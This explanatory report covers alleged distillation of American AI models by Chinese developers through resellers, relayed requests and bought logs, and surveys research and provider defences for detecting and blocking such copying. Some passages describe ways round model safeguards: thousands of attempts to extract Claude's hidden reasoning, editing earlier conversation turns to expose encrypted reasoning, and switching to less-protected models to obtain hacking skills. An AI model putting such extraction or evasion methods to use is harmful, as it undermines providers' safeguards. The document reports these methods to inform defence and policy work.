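### Transfer stations

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Many people in China use it anyway, through grey-market resellers known as transfer stations. A transfer station holds accounts with an American provider, passes its customers' requests through those accounts and sends back the answers, so the provider does not know who the customers are.

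Uren describes the trade using Zilan Qian's profile of it in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Some businesses specialise in supplying accounts, others in getting past identity checks or taking payment in local currency. The customers include students, professors, programmers, hobbyists and smaller resellers, and most have nothing to do with training AI models. Uren expects the market to survive most government action because it makes so much money.

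Customers can pay as little as 10% to 30% of the official price. The stations can sustain these prices because they have several ways to cut their own costs. They collect the free credits that providers give to new accounts. They also buy flat-rate subscriptions and divide each one among many people, so that little of the allowance goes unused. Anthropic says that some pay with stolen cards or use stolen API keys. Some also cheat their customers by charging for a frontier model and sending the request to a cheaper one.

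The station can earn money twice from the same answer, by charging the customer who asked the question and by selling a record of the conversation to a developer who wants the text for training. These records are useful to developers because, as Lambert observes, good requests are now often harder to find than good answers, and the log of a programmer's working day is full of realistic requests.

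According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought conversations of this kind from data vendors and used them for distillation. MiniMax allegedly used a shell company to set up its own reseller, which offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from China, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers from this selection and the reseller's hidden ownership that the purpose was to harvest customers' conversations. Anthropic does not say how many conversations MiniMax collected this way.

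Bought logs make the total harder to estimate. The original requests came from ordinary users, so Anthropic can't easily attribute them to the developer that later trained on them. The developer also can't be sure which model produced the text. If the station had secretly switched to a cheaper model, the developer may be training on text from an open-weight model that it could have run itself.

At these prices, money is probably not much of an obstacle. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 10,000 tokens, the length Epoch AI assumed for MiniMax, they would cost about $15 million at a round price of $10 per million tokens. With a transfer station's discount, they would cost $1.5 million to $4.5 million. The agencies say that Chinese companies also save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

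### Customers' requests passed to Claude

In its September report, Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek sent some of their own customers' requests to Claude. Anthropic says that over one ten-day period, Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and showed Claude's answers to people who thought they were using Moonshot's own Kimi model. Moonshot also allegedly saved at least some of the conversations for training. DeepSeek allegedly did something similar with selected customers who were using its models through outside coding tools.

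Anthropic says Xiaomi saved customers' sessions with its MiMo models and ran them through Claude afterwards. It found no sign that Xiaomi showed Claude's answers to customers. Most of this happened as a free trial of one MiMo model was ending, and Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi had offered and extended the trial partly to attract sessions from foreign programmers.

Passing a customer's request on to a frontier model may get the customer a better answer, and it gives the developer a real request paired with the model's response to train on. Anthropic says that the requests it received this way contained company code, working passwords, and the names and contact details of hundreds of people. Some came from military and police users. Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers that it was passing on their requests, and thinks that DeepSeek probably did not tell its own.

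*Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese news site, points out that if the allegation is true, some people who were impressed by Kimi were judging answers from Claude. It adds that how heavily Moonshot relied on Claude depends on what share of all requests it passed on. Nobody outside the company knows that share. The ten-day figure averages 30,000 requests a day, about an eighth of Moonshot's average daily traffic to Claude from May to July.

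Relaying cannot explain how well Kimi performs when outsiders download its weights and run them on their own computers. Outsiders could also have tested the allegation by comparing those results with answers from Moonshot's online service, but only while the relaying was going on.

### How Anthropic identified the companies

In February Anthropic said it had traced the requests using IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. It said the metadata led it to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that the timing of the requests it linked to MiniMax fitted that company's public product plans.

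In its September report, Anthropic again claims "high confidence" but says less about how it reached its conclusions. Some details suggest that investigators read what the developers' engineers had typed into Claude. For example, Anthropic says that Zhipu employees switched from its Fable model to an older Claude model and a rival company's model because they judged that those models had weaker safeguards.

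Outsiders can check very little of Anthropic's account of the distillation campaigns. Elsewhere in the same report, Anthropic describes an unrelated dating-app fraud and lists the domain names and a server address so that other investigators can look for them. It publishes nothing comparable for the distillation campaigns. Anthropic may have a sensible reason, since such a list could show the accused companies how they were detected.

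Transfer stations also make attribution harder. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed developers' requests with those of ordinary customers. Some of the accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic could therefore have identified the right companies but attributed the wrong number of exchanges to each.

Anthropic's accusation has some support from OpenAI, which on 30 September accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*). OpenAI can examine its own records, so its accusation is more than a repetition of Anthropic's.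 But Anthropic shares technical indicators with other American labs, so the two findings may not be fully independent. Both companies also compete with the developers they accuse.

A lawsuit might force the companies to show their evidence. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves U.S. Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) quotes a Chinese specialist in intellectual property compliance who says American companies have preferred lobbying to suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

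### The dates in the advisory

Part of the account of DeepSeek in the three government agencies' advisory cannot be right as written. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled from twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but many of those models did not exist when DeepSeek first released R1 and V3.

| Date | American models on the agencies' list | DeepSeek releases |
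|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | |
| December 2024 | | V3 |
| January 2025 | | R1 |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 | |
| March 2025 | | Updated V3 |
| April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Updated R1 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | V3.1 |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | V3.2, experimental version |
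| December 2025 | | V3.2 |

Eight of the twelve models in the table came out after R1. The table leaves out two others that the agencies named, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", because OpenAI never released models under those names. The agencies may mean GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, which came out in April 2025.

DeepSeek's later versions explain part of the discrepancy. DeepSeek could have used outputs from Claude 3.7 and the Gemini previews to train the updated R1 of May 2025, and outputs from Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 to train V3.2, released in December. But those last three models came out in August and September, so DeepSeek could not have distilled from them by mid-2025. Either the agencies' dates or their list must therefore be wrong, whichever version of V3 they meant.

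Perhaps the agencies had good records of which American models DeepSeek used over a longer period, but someone linked those records too loosely to DeepSeek's two best-known models. The evidence that DeepSeek had access to the American models could then be sound even though the claim about R1 is not. This affects one of the advisory's main arguments, that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it omits the value of distilled data. DeepSeek gave that figure for the first V3, in December 2024. Of the American models with recognisable names, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available in time to contribute to that version.

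The list of models that Moonshot used also shows signs of haste. It includes both "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana", which is a nickname for the same model. It also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI publishes for free, so Moonshot did not need a fraudulent account to train on its outputs.

### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

The agencies also say that Moonshot took "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Kratsios had made the same accusation in July. Randy Xian, who works at Moonshot, pointed out on X that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes Xian's post: "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS."

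Xian's dates leave out the few days in June when Fable was on sale before Anthropic switched it off. Xian also assumes in the joke that distillation would have to supply the whole model. Fifteen days is far too short for pre-training, but the Olmo 3 team completed all of its original post-training in nine days. If Moonshot had a nearly finished model in early July, it could in principle have collected text from Fable and used it for a last round of fine-tuning.

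Moonshot would have had only about two weeks to gather Fable 5's outputs, filter them, train K3 on them and test the result. Lambert thinks the outputs probably had no effect as training data on K3 or on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, though they could help later models.

Anthropic's September report does not support the agencies on this point, even though Anthropic has the records of who used Fable. The report attributes 23 million exchanges to Moonshot and says the campaigns Anthropic detected targeted its Opus-class models. It discusses Fable mainly in connection with Zhipu, which tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills and gave up. This doesn't prove that Moonshot did not use Fable, since it may have done so for purposes that Anthropic chose not to describe.

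Xian's reply does not address a more plausible accusation, that Moonshot used text from Opus in the final stages of training K3. Anthropic's count for Moonshot begins in May, at least six weeks before K3's launch, so Moonshot would have had much more time to do this. Anthropic says only that Moonshot extracted Opus's reasoning to train "its models", without naming K3.

### Chinese papers and policy documents

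Chinese authors have also published evidence. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and its findings appear in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The papers name the American models that researchers used and often explain why they chose them, so they are better evidence than a competitor's accusation, though the practice they document is milder.

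In one of the papers, the Shanghai study that distilled OpenAI's o1, Huang's team selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and translated them with GPT-4o mini to make a bilingual training set. In April 2025 Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese. In February 2026 a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for groups of AI agents working on programming problems, then used the plans to train a smaller model to organise such work.

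Reuters also found that companies were building software to automate distillation and that specialist workers were preparing the training material. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is appealing because a team can pay once for an American model's answer to a difficult question and then use it repeatedly.

These papers show that training on the outputs of American models is a normal part of Chinese AI research, and that some of the people doing it work for major companies. They do not show fraudulent accounts or millions of exchanges. The projects that Reuters describes are small, and several used GPT-4o, which was no longer a frontier model by 2026. Researchers in other countries do similar work. The papers are not evidence that any company also ran a much larger secret collection, though a company could do both.

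Sources differ on how far the Chinese state is involved. *Adversarial Distillation: China's Campaign to Extract American AI Capabilities* (2026), a report by the American think tank CNAS, treats the distillation of American models as part of the Communist Party's effort to overcome chip controls. The US agencies are more cautious and say that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". Reuters found government documents in which Beijing encourages distillation, partly so that manufacturers can use cheaper and smaller models, but none that instructed companies to distil American models.

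Companies can follow a policy of this kind without using a foreign model as the teacher. For example, a factory that wants a small model to inspect parts can have one distilled from Qwen or DeepSeek, whose developers publish the weights. The documents would make a Chinese company confident that officials approve of distillation, but they do not show whether anyone in government knew about the accounts that Anthropic describes.

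### Replies from Beijing and the companies

Chinese officials have answered each round of accusations. In April the Chinese embassy called the White House's claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. In July Beijing rejected the accusation against Moonshot and said China's AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). After the September advisory, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning again credited China's "self-reliance and strength", according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News as *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

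The Commerce Ministry's reply to the advisory had more substance. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation a "neutral technical means" that companies everywhere use, accused Washington of trying to preserve a monopoly in computing power and data, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies. The spokesperson mostly defended the technique itself, which is not in dispute, and called the accusations groundless without saying that Chinese companies had refrained from training on American outputs.

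The ministry also accused the United States of a double standard, saying that American companies train on the outputs of Chinese models. Some American researchers do, including the OpenThoughts team, which used Alibaba's QwQ-32B. But Alibaba published that model's weights for others to use, and DeepSeek's terms for R1 expressly allow distillation, as 林 notes. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the use of their outputs to build competing models. The accusation is strongest if one thinks providers should have no right to impose such a restriction.

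State media have focused on the lack of evidence. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, say the advisory provided none. The agencies do list models and skills for DeepSeek and Moonshot, but they don't explain how they know the companies used them. In June, the newspaper had quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, who called Anthropic's claims about Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, reported that Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment.

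The other companies have been almost as quiet. Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg on the September allegations, and DeepSeek did not answer a request sent outside office hours, according to 林. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press about the advisory. Their silence leaves the more specific claims unanswered, though it isn't an admission, particularly for companies that face possible sanctions. Moonshot could say whether it passed customers' requests to Claude without revealing how it trains its models.

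Chinese officials have conceded a little more in private than in public. At meetings in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators that some collection of American models' outputs might amount to theft of intellectual property. According to a US official who described the talks to Reuters, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against conduct that did amount to theft, but it made no concrete commitments.

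## Tracing and blocking the copying of outputs

When American companies accuse Chinese developers of distillation, their evidence comes mostly from account records that outsiders cannot inspect. But anyone can prompt a released model and, if its developer publishes the weights, measure the probability it assigns to a given passage. Several research groups have used these methods to look for traces of one model's outputs in another.

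All of their methods share a confound, because a model can pick up ChatGPT's habits without its developer sending any requests to OpenAI. The public web is full of text written by ChatGPT, Claude and other models, and developers collect trillions of tokens of web text for pre-training. A model can learn these habits from pages that ChatGPT users posted, from a published dataset, or from another model trained on ChatGPT's answers.

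### Models that give another model's name

The simplest evidence of copying is a model that identifies itself as another developer's. *Just Ask* (2026) questioned 41 models and found that 11 named the wrong developer. Five named OpenAI, four named DeepSeek and four named Anthropic, with some giving more than one wrong answer. The 11 included several models from American organisations and one from the French company Mistral. *STEMMA* (2026) used prompts designed to confuse models about their identity and found that most of the wrong answers named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

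A model's claim to be another company's chatbot is weak evidence of distillation. Famous chatbots introduce themselves in many transcripts on the web, so a model trained on those transcripts may complete the sentence "I am a language model made by" with the most common name. Some wrong answers have no obvious source, such as when Baidu's ERNIE said it was made by "OpenCore AI". A correct answer doesn't rule out distillation either, because developers can easily train a model to give the right name.

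### Classifiers that recognise a model's style

A model's writing style can help identify it even after it has been renamed. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 answers from each of five chat models, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each model and tested it on the rest. It picked the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Shuffling the words in each answer barely reduced the accuracy, so much of the signal is in word choice. Accuracy stayed above 90% when another model rephrased or translated the answers. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, found that such patterns remain detectable in distilled models but weaken when the wording changes.

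These classifiers identify which model wrote a text, not how that model acquired its style. A classifier trained on five models will attribute text from a sixth to whichever of the five is the closest match, whether the similarity comes from distillation, AI-written web pages or shared pre-training data. A difference in style also proves little. The classifier could tell ChatGPT from DeepSeek's V3 97.2% of the time, but DeepSeek could have trained V3 on some of ChatGPT's answers and still ended up with a distinct style.

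### Statistical tests of descent

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare a suspect model with an older relative, such as the base model its developer started from. They collect answers from several possible teachers and measure how well each of the two models predicts them. The score for a teacher is

*f* = ℓ(older model) − ℓ(suspect)

where ℓ is the average of −log *p* over the tokens of the teacher's answers. Suppose the loss on DeepSeek-R1's answers is 1.2 for the older model and 0.7 for the suspect, while the loss on Llama's answers falls only from 1.0 to 0.9. R1 scores 0.5 and Llama 0.1, so R1 is the likelier teacher.

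The subtraction is necessary because some text is easy for any model to predict. Using the suspect's loss alone, the team never identified the right teacher for students of Qwen3-8B or gpt-oss-120b, but with the subtraction they identified it for all 19 students they had trained. In a separate trial, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher.

Those tests assumed that the real teacher was among the candidates, which a real investigator wouldn't know. The team therefore also required the top candidate to lead the next by a set margin before they named it the teacher. They then removed the real teacher from the list to see whether the test would identify another model as the teacher.

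| Models tested | Models used to set the threshold | Real teacher detected | False accusations with the real teacher removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 students the team trained | Other students of the same teachers | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| The same 19 | Students of other teachers only | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
| 7 public students of DeepSeek-R1 | The other six | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

The false accusations in the second row would be a serious problem in a real dispute. A provider could reduce the risk by distilling a few student models from its own model and using them to set the threshold.

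The test needs the suspect's token probabilities, so it works best on open-weight models. It also needs the teacher's reasoning traces. When the team used only R1's final answers, their success rate in identifying R1 as the teacher fell from 100% to zero. Outsiders therefore can't reliably use the test to investigate copying from Claude or OpenAI's reasoning models, because Anthropic and OpenAI hide the full traces. The companies could run the test themselves, but the public would again have to trust the accuser's evidence.

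Rawat and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, also tried the method on models whose history is disputed. OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top as possible teachers of DeepSeek-R1. R1 ranked first as a possible teacher of Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which came out two months after R1. For OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the leading candidates were R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, though the team had no suitable earlier related model to compare the gpt-oss models with. They call all of these results preliminary.

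If they are right, text from o1 influenced R1, text from R1 influenced QwQ-32B, and the American OpenThoughts team then trained its student models on QwQ-32B's answers. Traces of o1 in one of those student models would not show that the team had queried o1.

A second clue about R1 involves unusual typographic characters. The o1 and o3 models use them more often than other models, and models trained on their outputs do the same. The team measured how much worse a model predicts o1's text when those characters are replaced with plain codes. The gap was 0.057 to 0.073 for four models known to have trained on o1's text, and 0.94 for R1. R1's much larger gap is hard to interpret, and may partly reflect the choice of a much smaller DeepSeek model for comparison. Three of the nine control models, all from Google, also had small but statistically significant gaps. The result is consistent with OpenAI's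 accusation against DeepSeek, but it doesn't show how any o1 text reached R1.

Chen and Du (2026), in the short conference paper *Poster*, trained 50 small models on a teacher's reasoning and 50 on reference answers, then checked which group a suspect model resembled more. The test identified every distilled suspect and flagged no independent one. With only 50 independent models for comparison, it can't establish a false-positive rate below about 2%. The auditor must also know some of the questions the suspect was trained on, which a provider might find in its logs, and must imitate the suspect's training procedure. The independent models in the study had not been fine-tuned on the teacher's text, but an innocent developer might have used a public dataset that contained it.

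### Watermarks that survive in a student

A provider can make copying easier to prove by marking its outputs in advance. When several words would fit, a random number normally decides which one the model writes. A provider that watermarks its text derives this number from a secret key and the few words before it. In the Gumbel-max method, the key assigns each candidate token *v* a number *R*ᵥ between 0 and 1, and the model writes the token with the highest value of

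*R*ᵥ^(1/*p*ᵥ)

where *p*ᵥ is the token's probability. Suppose "fast" has a probability of 0.6 and "quick" 0.4, and the key gives them 0.5 and 0.8. The values are 0.31 and 0.57, so the model writes "quick". Over many different contexts it would still choose "fast" 60% of the time, so a reader notices nothing. Someone with the key can recompute the numbers and add up −ln(1 − *R*) for the tokens in a text. The average is 1 per token in ordinary text and higher in marked text.

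A student model trained on watermarked text picks up a faint preference for the same tokens. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) called this effect radioactivity, a term other researchers had introduced for images. They gave watermarked text to a fine-tuned model and checked how often it predicted tokens favored by the watermark key. With access to the model's weights, they could detect the watermark even when only 5% of the fine-tuning text carried it. A model that had not been trained on watermarked text would produce a result this strong less than once in 100,000 tests.

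Detection is harder when the tester sees only the suspect's text. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Meta for this case and tests it on 1,200 students of a watermarked teacher, with up to 8.2 billion weights each. The method calculates how training on the suspect's text would change a separate small model. It does the same for teacher text marked with the real key and with 999 decoy keys, and removes the changes that text from unmarked models would also cause. The suspect would match the real key better than every decoy by chance only one time in 1,000. At this false-positive rate, the test caught 79% of the students when the watermark depended on one preceding token, and 45% when it depended on three. The best earlier method caught 29% and 1.3%.

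The test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the students' training text carried the mark, and it caught more than nine in ten students only when about 75% of the text did. Detection also depended on the subject of the tester's questions. In the harder setting, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the test caught 83% of one group of students on mathematics problems like those they had trained on, 10% on simpler school problems and 1% on ordinary chat. Further fine-tuning on unmarked text also weakened detection. A commercial model trained on text from many sources would be much harder to catch than these students.

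Watermarks partly solve the problem that two models may share a style by accident, because an unrelated model's outputs should not match a secret key more often than chance allows. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) found that one such test flagged models trained on the outputs of an unwatermarked model slightly more often than its 1% target for false positives, and recommends including such models as controls.

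The mark still doesn't show how the text reached the student model. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says that the mark carries no information about the customer or conversation. Customers also post Claude's writing on the web, where any developer can collect it. A more sensitive test is more likely to detect marked text that a developer gathered innocently.

Anthropic adopted its watermark to comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated text. The watermark uses a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID method. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, models launched in the EU since 2 August 2026 carry the mark from the start. The campaigns that Anthropic has described in detail ended before then, so the mark can't help confirm them. The mark is also sparse in code and factual statements, where few words can be swapped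 without causing errors. Mathematical reasoning seems to leave enough freedom in wording for a watermark, since Meta's tests worked on it.

Watermarking text has little effect on its usefulness for training. In *TextSeal* (2026), by Sander, Chang and colleagues, a student model scored 64.5% on a set of school mathematics problems before training, 75.2% after training on text watermarked with SynthID, and 75.5% after training on unwatermarked text.

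Watermarking seems to reduce the quality of answers only slightly for honest users. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) compared marked and unmarked answers from two open-weight models to 500 questions, and a judge had almost no preference between them. The mark could cause other problems. For example, a press release that a person wrote and Claude tidied up may carry an AI signature, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). Anthropic says that when Claude only lightly edits a text, the result may contain too few of Claude's words for anyone to detect the mark.

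### Finding suspicious customers

Providers would rather stop the collection of outputs than prove it afterwards. Individual requests often look harmless, so Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts, such as small variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times. Anthropic says DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated bursts. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance.

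Limits on each account's usage would prevent only some of this copying. A limit might have slowed Alibaba's campaign, which at its peak used more than 3,500 accounts averaging roughly 850 exchanges a day each. But Moonshot allegedly spread the customer requests it passed to Claude over so many accounts that each sent fewer than six a day. A limit low enough to stop those requests would make Claude useless to most paying customers.

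Anthropic therefore tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts before acting, so it can ban them all together. This has had mixed results. When it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to another pool.

In its reports, Anthropic doesn't say how often it blocks honest customers by mistake. Even a low error rate could affect many people, because honest accounts greatly outnumber fraudulent ones. Suppose a provider has 10 million honest accounts and 5,000 fraudulent ones, and it bans every fraudulent account but also one honest account in 1,000. It would ban 10,000 honest accounts, two-thirds of all the accounts it banned. Researchers who send thousands of similar questions to test a model would be at particular risk.

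Identity checks can reduce these errors by giving flagged customers a way to prove who they are. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, want providers to check customers' identities roughly as banks do, especially when customers buy access in large volumes. Anthropic requires checks when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and bans accounts that fail. It has also tightened verification in programmes for students, security researchers and start-ups, which fraudsters had often exploited. Those groups now have to provide more personal information or prove more about themselves. Identity checks are less effective against the use of stolen API keys, because the keys' owners may have passed every check.

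American companies also share information about suspicious accounts, because collectors spread their requests over several providers and cloud platforms. But a customer whom one company wrongly flags could lose access to several companies' services as a result, with no easy way to find out which company made the mistake. Investigations can also expose the conversations of people who never chose to deal with the provider, as happened with the Moonshot and DeepSeek customers whose requests reached Claude.

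### Hiding the reasoning

Reasoning traces are among the most valuable outputs for training, so Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning instead of showing it in full. The company says this makes collected transcripts less useful, but it has not published a measurement of the effect.

Outside evidence suggests the protection is limited. Chang and colleagues cite research in which student models trained on text reconstructed from answers and short summaries gained much of the benefit of the original traces. The Shanghai team that distilled o1 also worked without its full reasoning. Anthropic reports that one developer sent more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different way to extract Claude's reasoning. Claude's defences stopped the vast majority, but the developer used the few that succeeded to start a larger campaign.

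Anthropic added a feature called preserved thinking with Claude Fable 5.1. In an exchange through the API, the customer's software sends the earlier conversation back with each new request, and Claude's earlier reasoning stays encrypted. Anthropic says collectors often edit the surrounding conversation to make Claude reveal that reasoning. Preserved thinking prevents new API accounts from changing the instructions, tools or messages that came before the reasoning. Anthropic hasn't reported how well this works.

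Both measures inconvenience honest users. Someone who sees only a summary will find it harder to locate the step where a calculation went wrong, or to judge whether Claude reached a correct answer for a bad reason. Programmers sometimes edit a conversation for ordinary purposes, such as removing old material to save money, and new customers may have to design their software differently. Anthropic limits the feature to new accounts, which spares existing customers this work but leaves their accounts less protected.

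### Answers that teach badly

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, to make the collected text less useful. Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards to make outputs less useful for distillation without making the service worse for legitimate customers. Neither the agencies nor Anthropic has published results. The agencies warn that Chinese developers check the quality of collected answers to detect such countermeasures.

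Researchers are also trying to design outputs that remain useful to readers but are poor training data for other models. In antidistillation sampling, for example, the original model adjusts its choice of tokens so that a student model trained on them improves less. The difficulty is reducing the student's performance much more than the quality of the outputs customers receive.

Inserting mistakes into outputs may not be enough to prevent copying. OpenThoughts found no clear benefit from removing answers that looked wrong, which suggests that a student model can tolerate a fair number of mistakes. It also found that its students learned almost nothing about programming from the code answers of Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, so text from a capable model can be nearly worthless to a particular student. That result is more encouraging for defenders, but nobody designed Phi's answers to have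 this effect, and a different student might learn well from them.

Altered answers could do more harm to honest users than any other defence described here, because a customer may act on a subtly worse answer without noticing the change. A customer who loses access at least knows it and can appeal. Transfer stations mix developers' requests with those of students and programmers, so a provider that alters the answers to a suspicious account could put faults into an ordinary person's code. When a Chinese company passes its own customers' requests to Claude, those customers would get the altered answers too. Refusing a request avoids this danger, but the collector then learns that the provider has noticed.

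### Zhipu's change of target

Anthropic describes a case in which safeguards deterred a developer from using one model, but the developer then used others. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu wanted to improve its model's hacking skills. Its researchers turned public records of software flaws into practice challenges and looked for a frontier model to solve them. They gave up on Claude Fable because its safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity degraded the results too much. Zhipu then turned to two models that its employees judged less protected. It distilled from the top model of another American company, and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers.

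Anthropic's account makes its newest model look better than a rival's, and because Anthropic doesn't name the rival, no one has been able to answer it. But one of the weaker models was Anthropic's own. Providers commonly keep selling older models after releasing a better-protected one, and a collector can choose among all of them.

If the account is accurate, Fable's safeguards protected Fable, but Zhipu still got what it wanted from an American model. A skill is only as well protected as the least protected model whose outputs are good enough to train another model in it. The switch may still have given Zhipu a worse result if Fable was better at hacking, although the most capable model's outputs aren't always the best for training.

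Other American companies could adopt Fable's safeguards, but this would make their models less helpful to security staff who need to find flaws in their own systems. Even if they did, Zhipu could train on the outputs of an open-weight model run on its own computers, where no provider could see or block the requests.

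## Training data that crosses borders

A developer can also train on foreign text without querying a foreign model. Public datasets contain trillions of tokens of it, some written by people and some by models, and specialist companies sell more.

### Web pages, code and papers

Most large language models start from copies of the same web pages. Common Crawl, an American non-profit, has collected pages since 2008 and releases them for free in batches of two billion or more. Most of each batch is useless for training. Finding good filters takes many experiments, so a team that publishes its filtered text saves others much of that work.

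Developers in other countries have reused some of these filtered collections. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi filtered Common Crawl, an American charity's archive of web pages, to make RefinedWeb, a collection of about five trillion tokens. It trained its Falcon models on RefinedWeb and published 600 billion of the tokens. More than half of the training text for Singapore's first SEA-LION model, including most of its English, later came from RefinedWeb.

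Developers also use computer code from public repositories, mostly on the American site GitHub, and scientific papers from preprint servers. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how a Chinese team used all of these sources. The team used 500,000 pages from OpenWebMath, a public collection of mathematical web pages, to train a small classifier to recognise similar pages. They ran the classifier over 40 billion Common Crawl pages, added pages from websites it had partly missed to the training examples, and repeated the process. After four rounds they had 35.5 million pages, containing 120 billion tokens. They mixed these with GitHub code and scientific papers to continue training one of DeepSeek's coding models.

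Few recent reports from commercial developers are as specific.

| Model | Country | What its developers say about pre-training data |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B (2023) | United Arab Emirates | One trillion tokens, mostly RefinedWeb |
| SEA-LION 7B (2023) | Singapore | RefinedWeb for English, and mC4, Google's filtered version of Common Crawl, for several Asian languages |
| Swallow (2024) | Japan | A Japanese collection of 312 billion characters, taken from Common Crawl |
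| Apertus (2025) | Switzerland | 15 trillion tokens, including FineWeb collections made from Common Crawl, and public code |
| Mistral 7B (2023) | France | Nothing |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | China | 14.8 trillion tokens, no named web source |
| Qwen3 (2025) | China | 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages, no named web source |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | China | 15.5 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and "knowledge" |

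DeepSeek used to disclose more about its training data. Its January 2024 report on its first general language model described removing duplicates across 91 Common Crawl batches. American companies are just as secretive, and copyright lawsuits give all of them a reason to be. Developers may still be using these sources. In the newsletter Interconnected (not Lambert's Interconnects), a commentator who toured China's leading labs in 2026 recalls one researcher there saying how much he loved Common Crawl.

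### Published answers from other people's models

Many public datasets consist of an AI model's answers. Anyone who downloads one can fine-tune another model on those answers without sending the original model's provider a request that it could refuse or trace.

UltraChat is a well-documented example. In 2023 researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing had two copies of ChatGPT talk to each other, one as the user and the other as the assistant. They published about 1.5 million of these conversations under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. A team at Hugging Face, a Franco-American company that hosts models and datasets, selected 200,000 of them and fine-tuned Mistral 7B on those. The team then trained the model on UltraFeedback, a dataset that Tsinghua researchers also worked on, in which GPT-4 had scored four answers to each of 64,000 requests. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and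 colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting model.

ChatGPT's behaviour had thus passed from California through a Chinese university into a French model. Each training run took two to four hours on 16 chips. Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on a conversation test, against 6.86 for a Llama 2 chat model ten times its size. But GPT-4 graded that test, and its scores had also guided the training, so the result may overstate Zephyr's ability. The South Korean company Upstage used a cleaned version of UltraFeedback for its SOLAR model.

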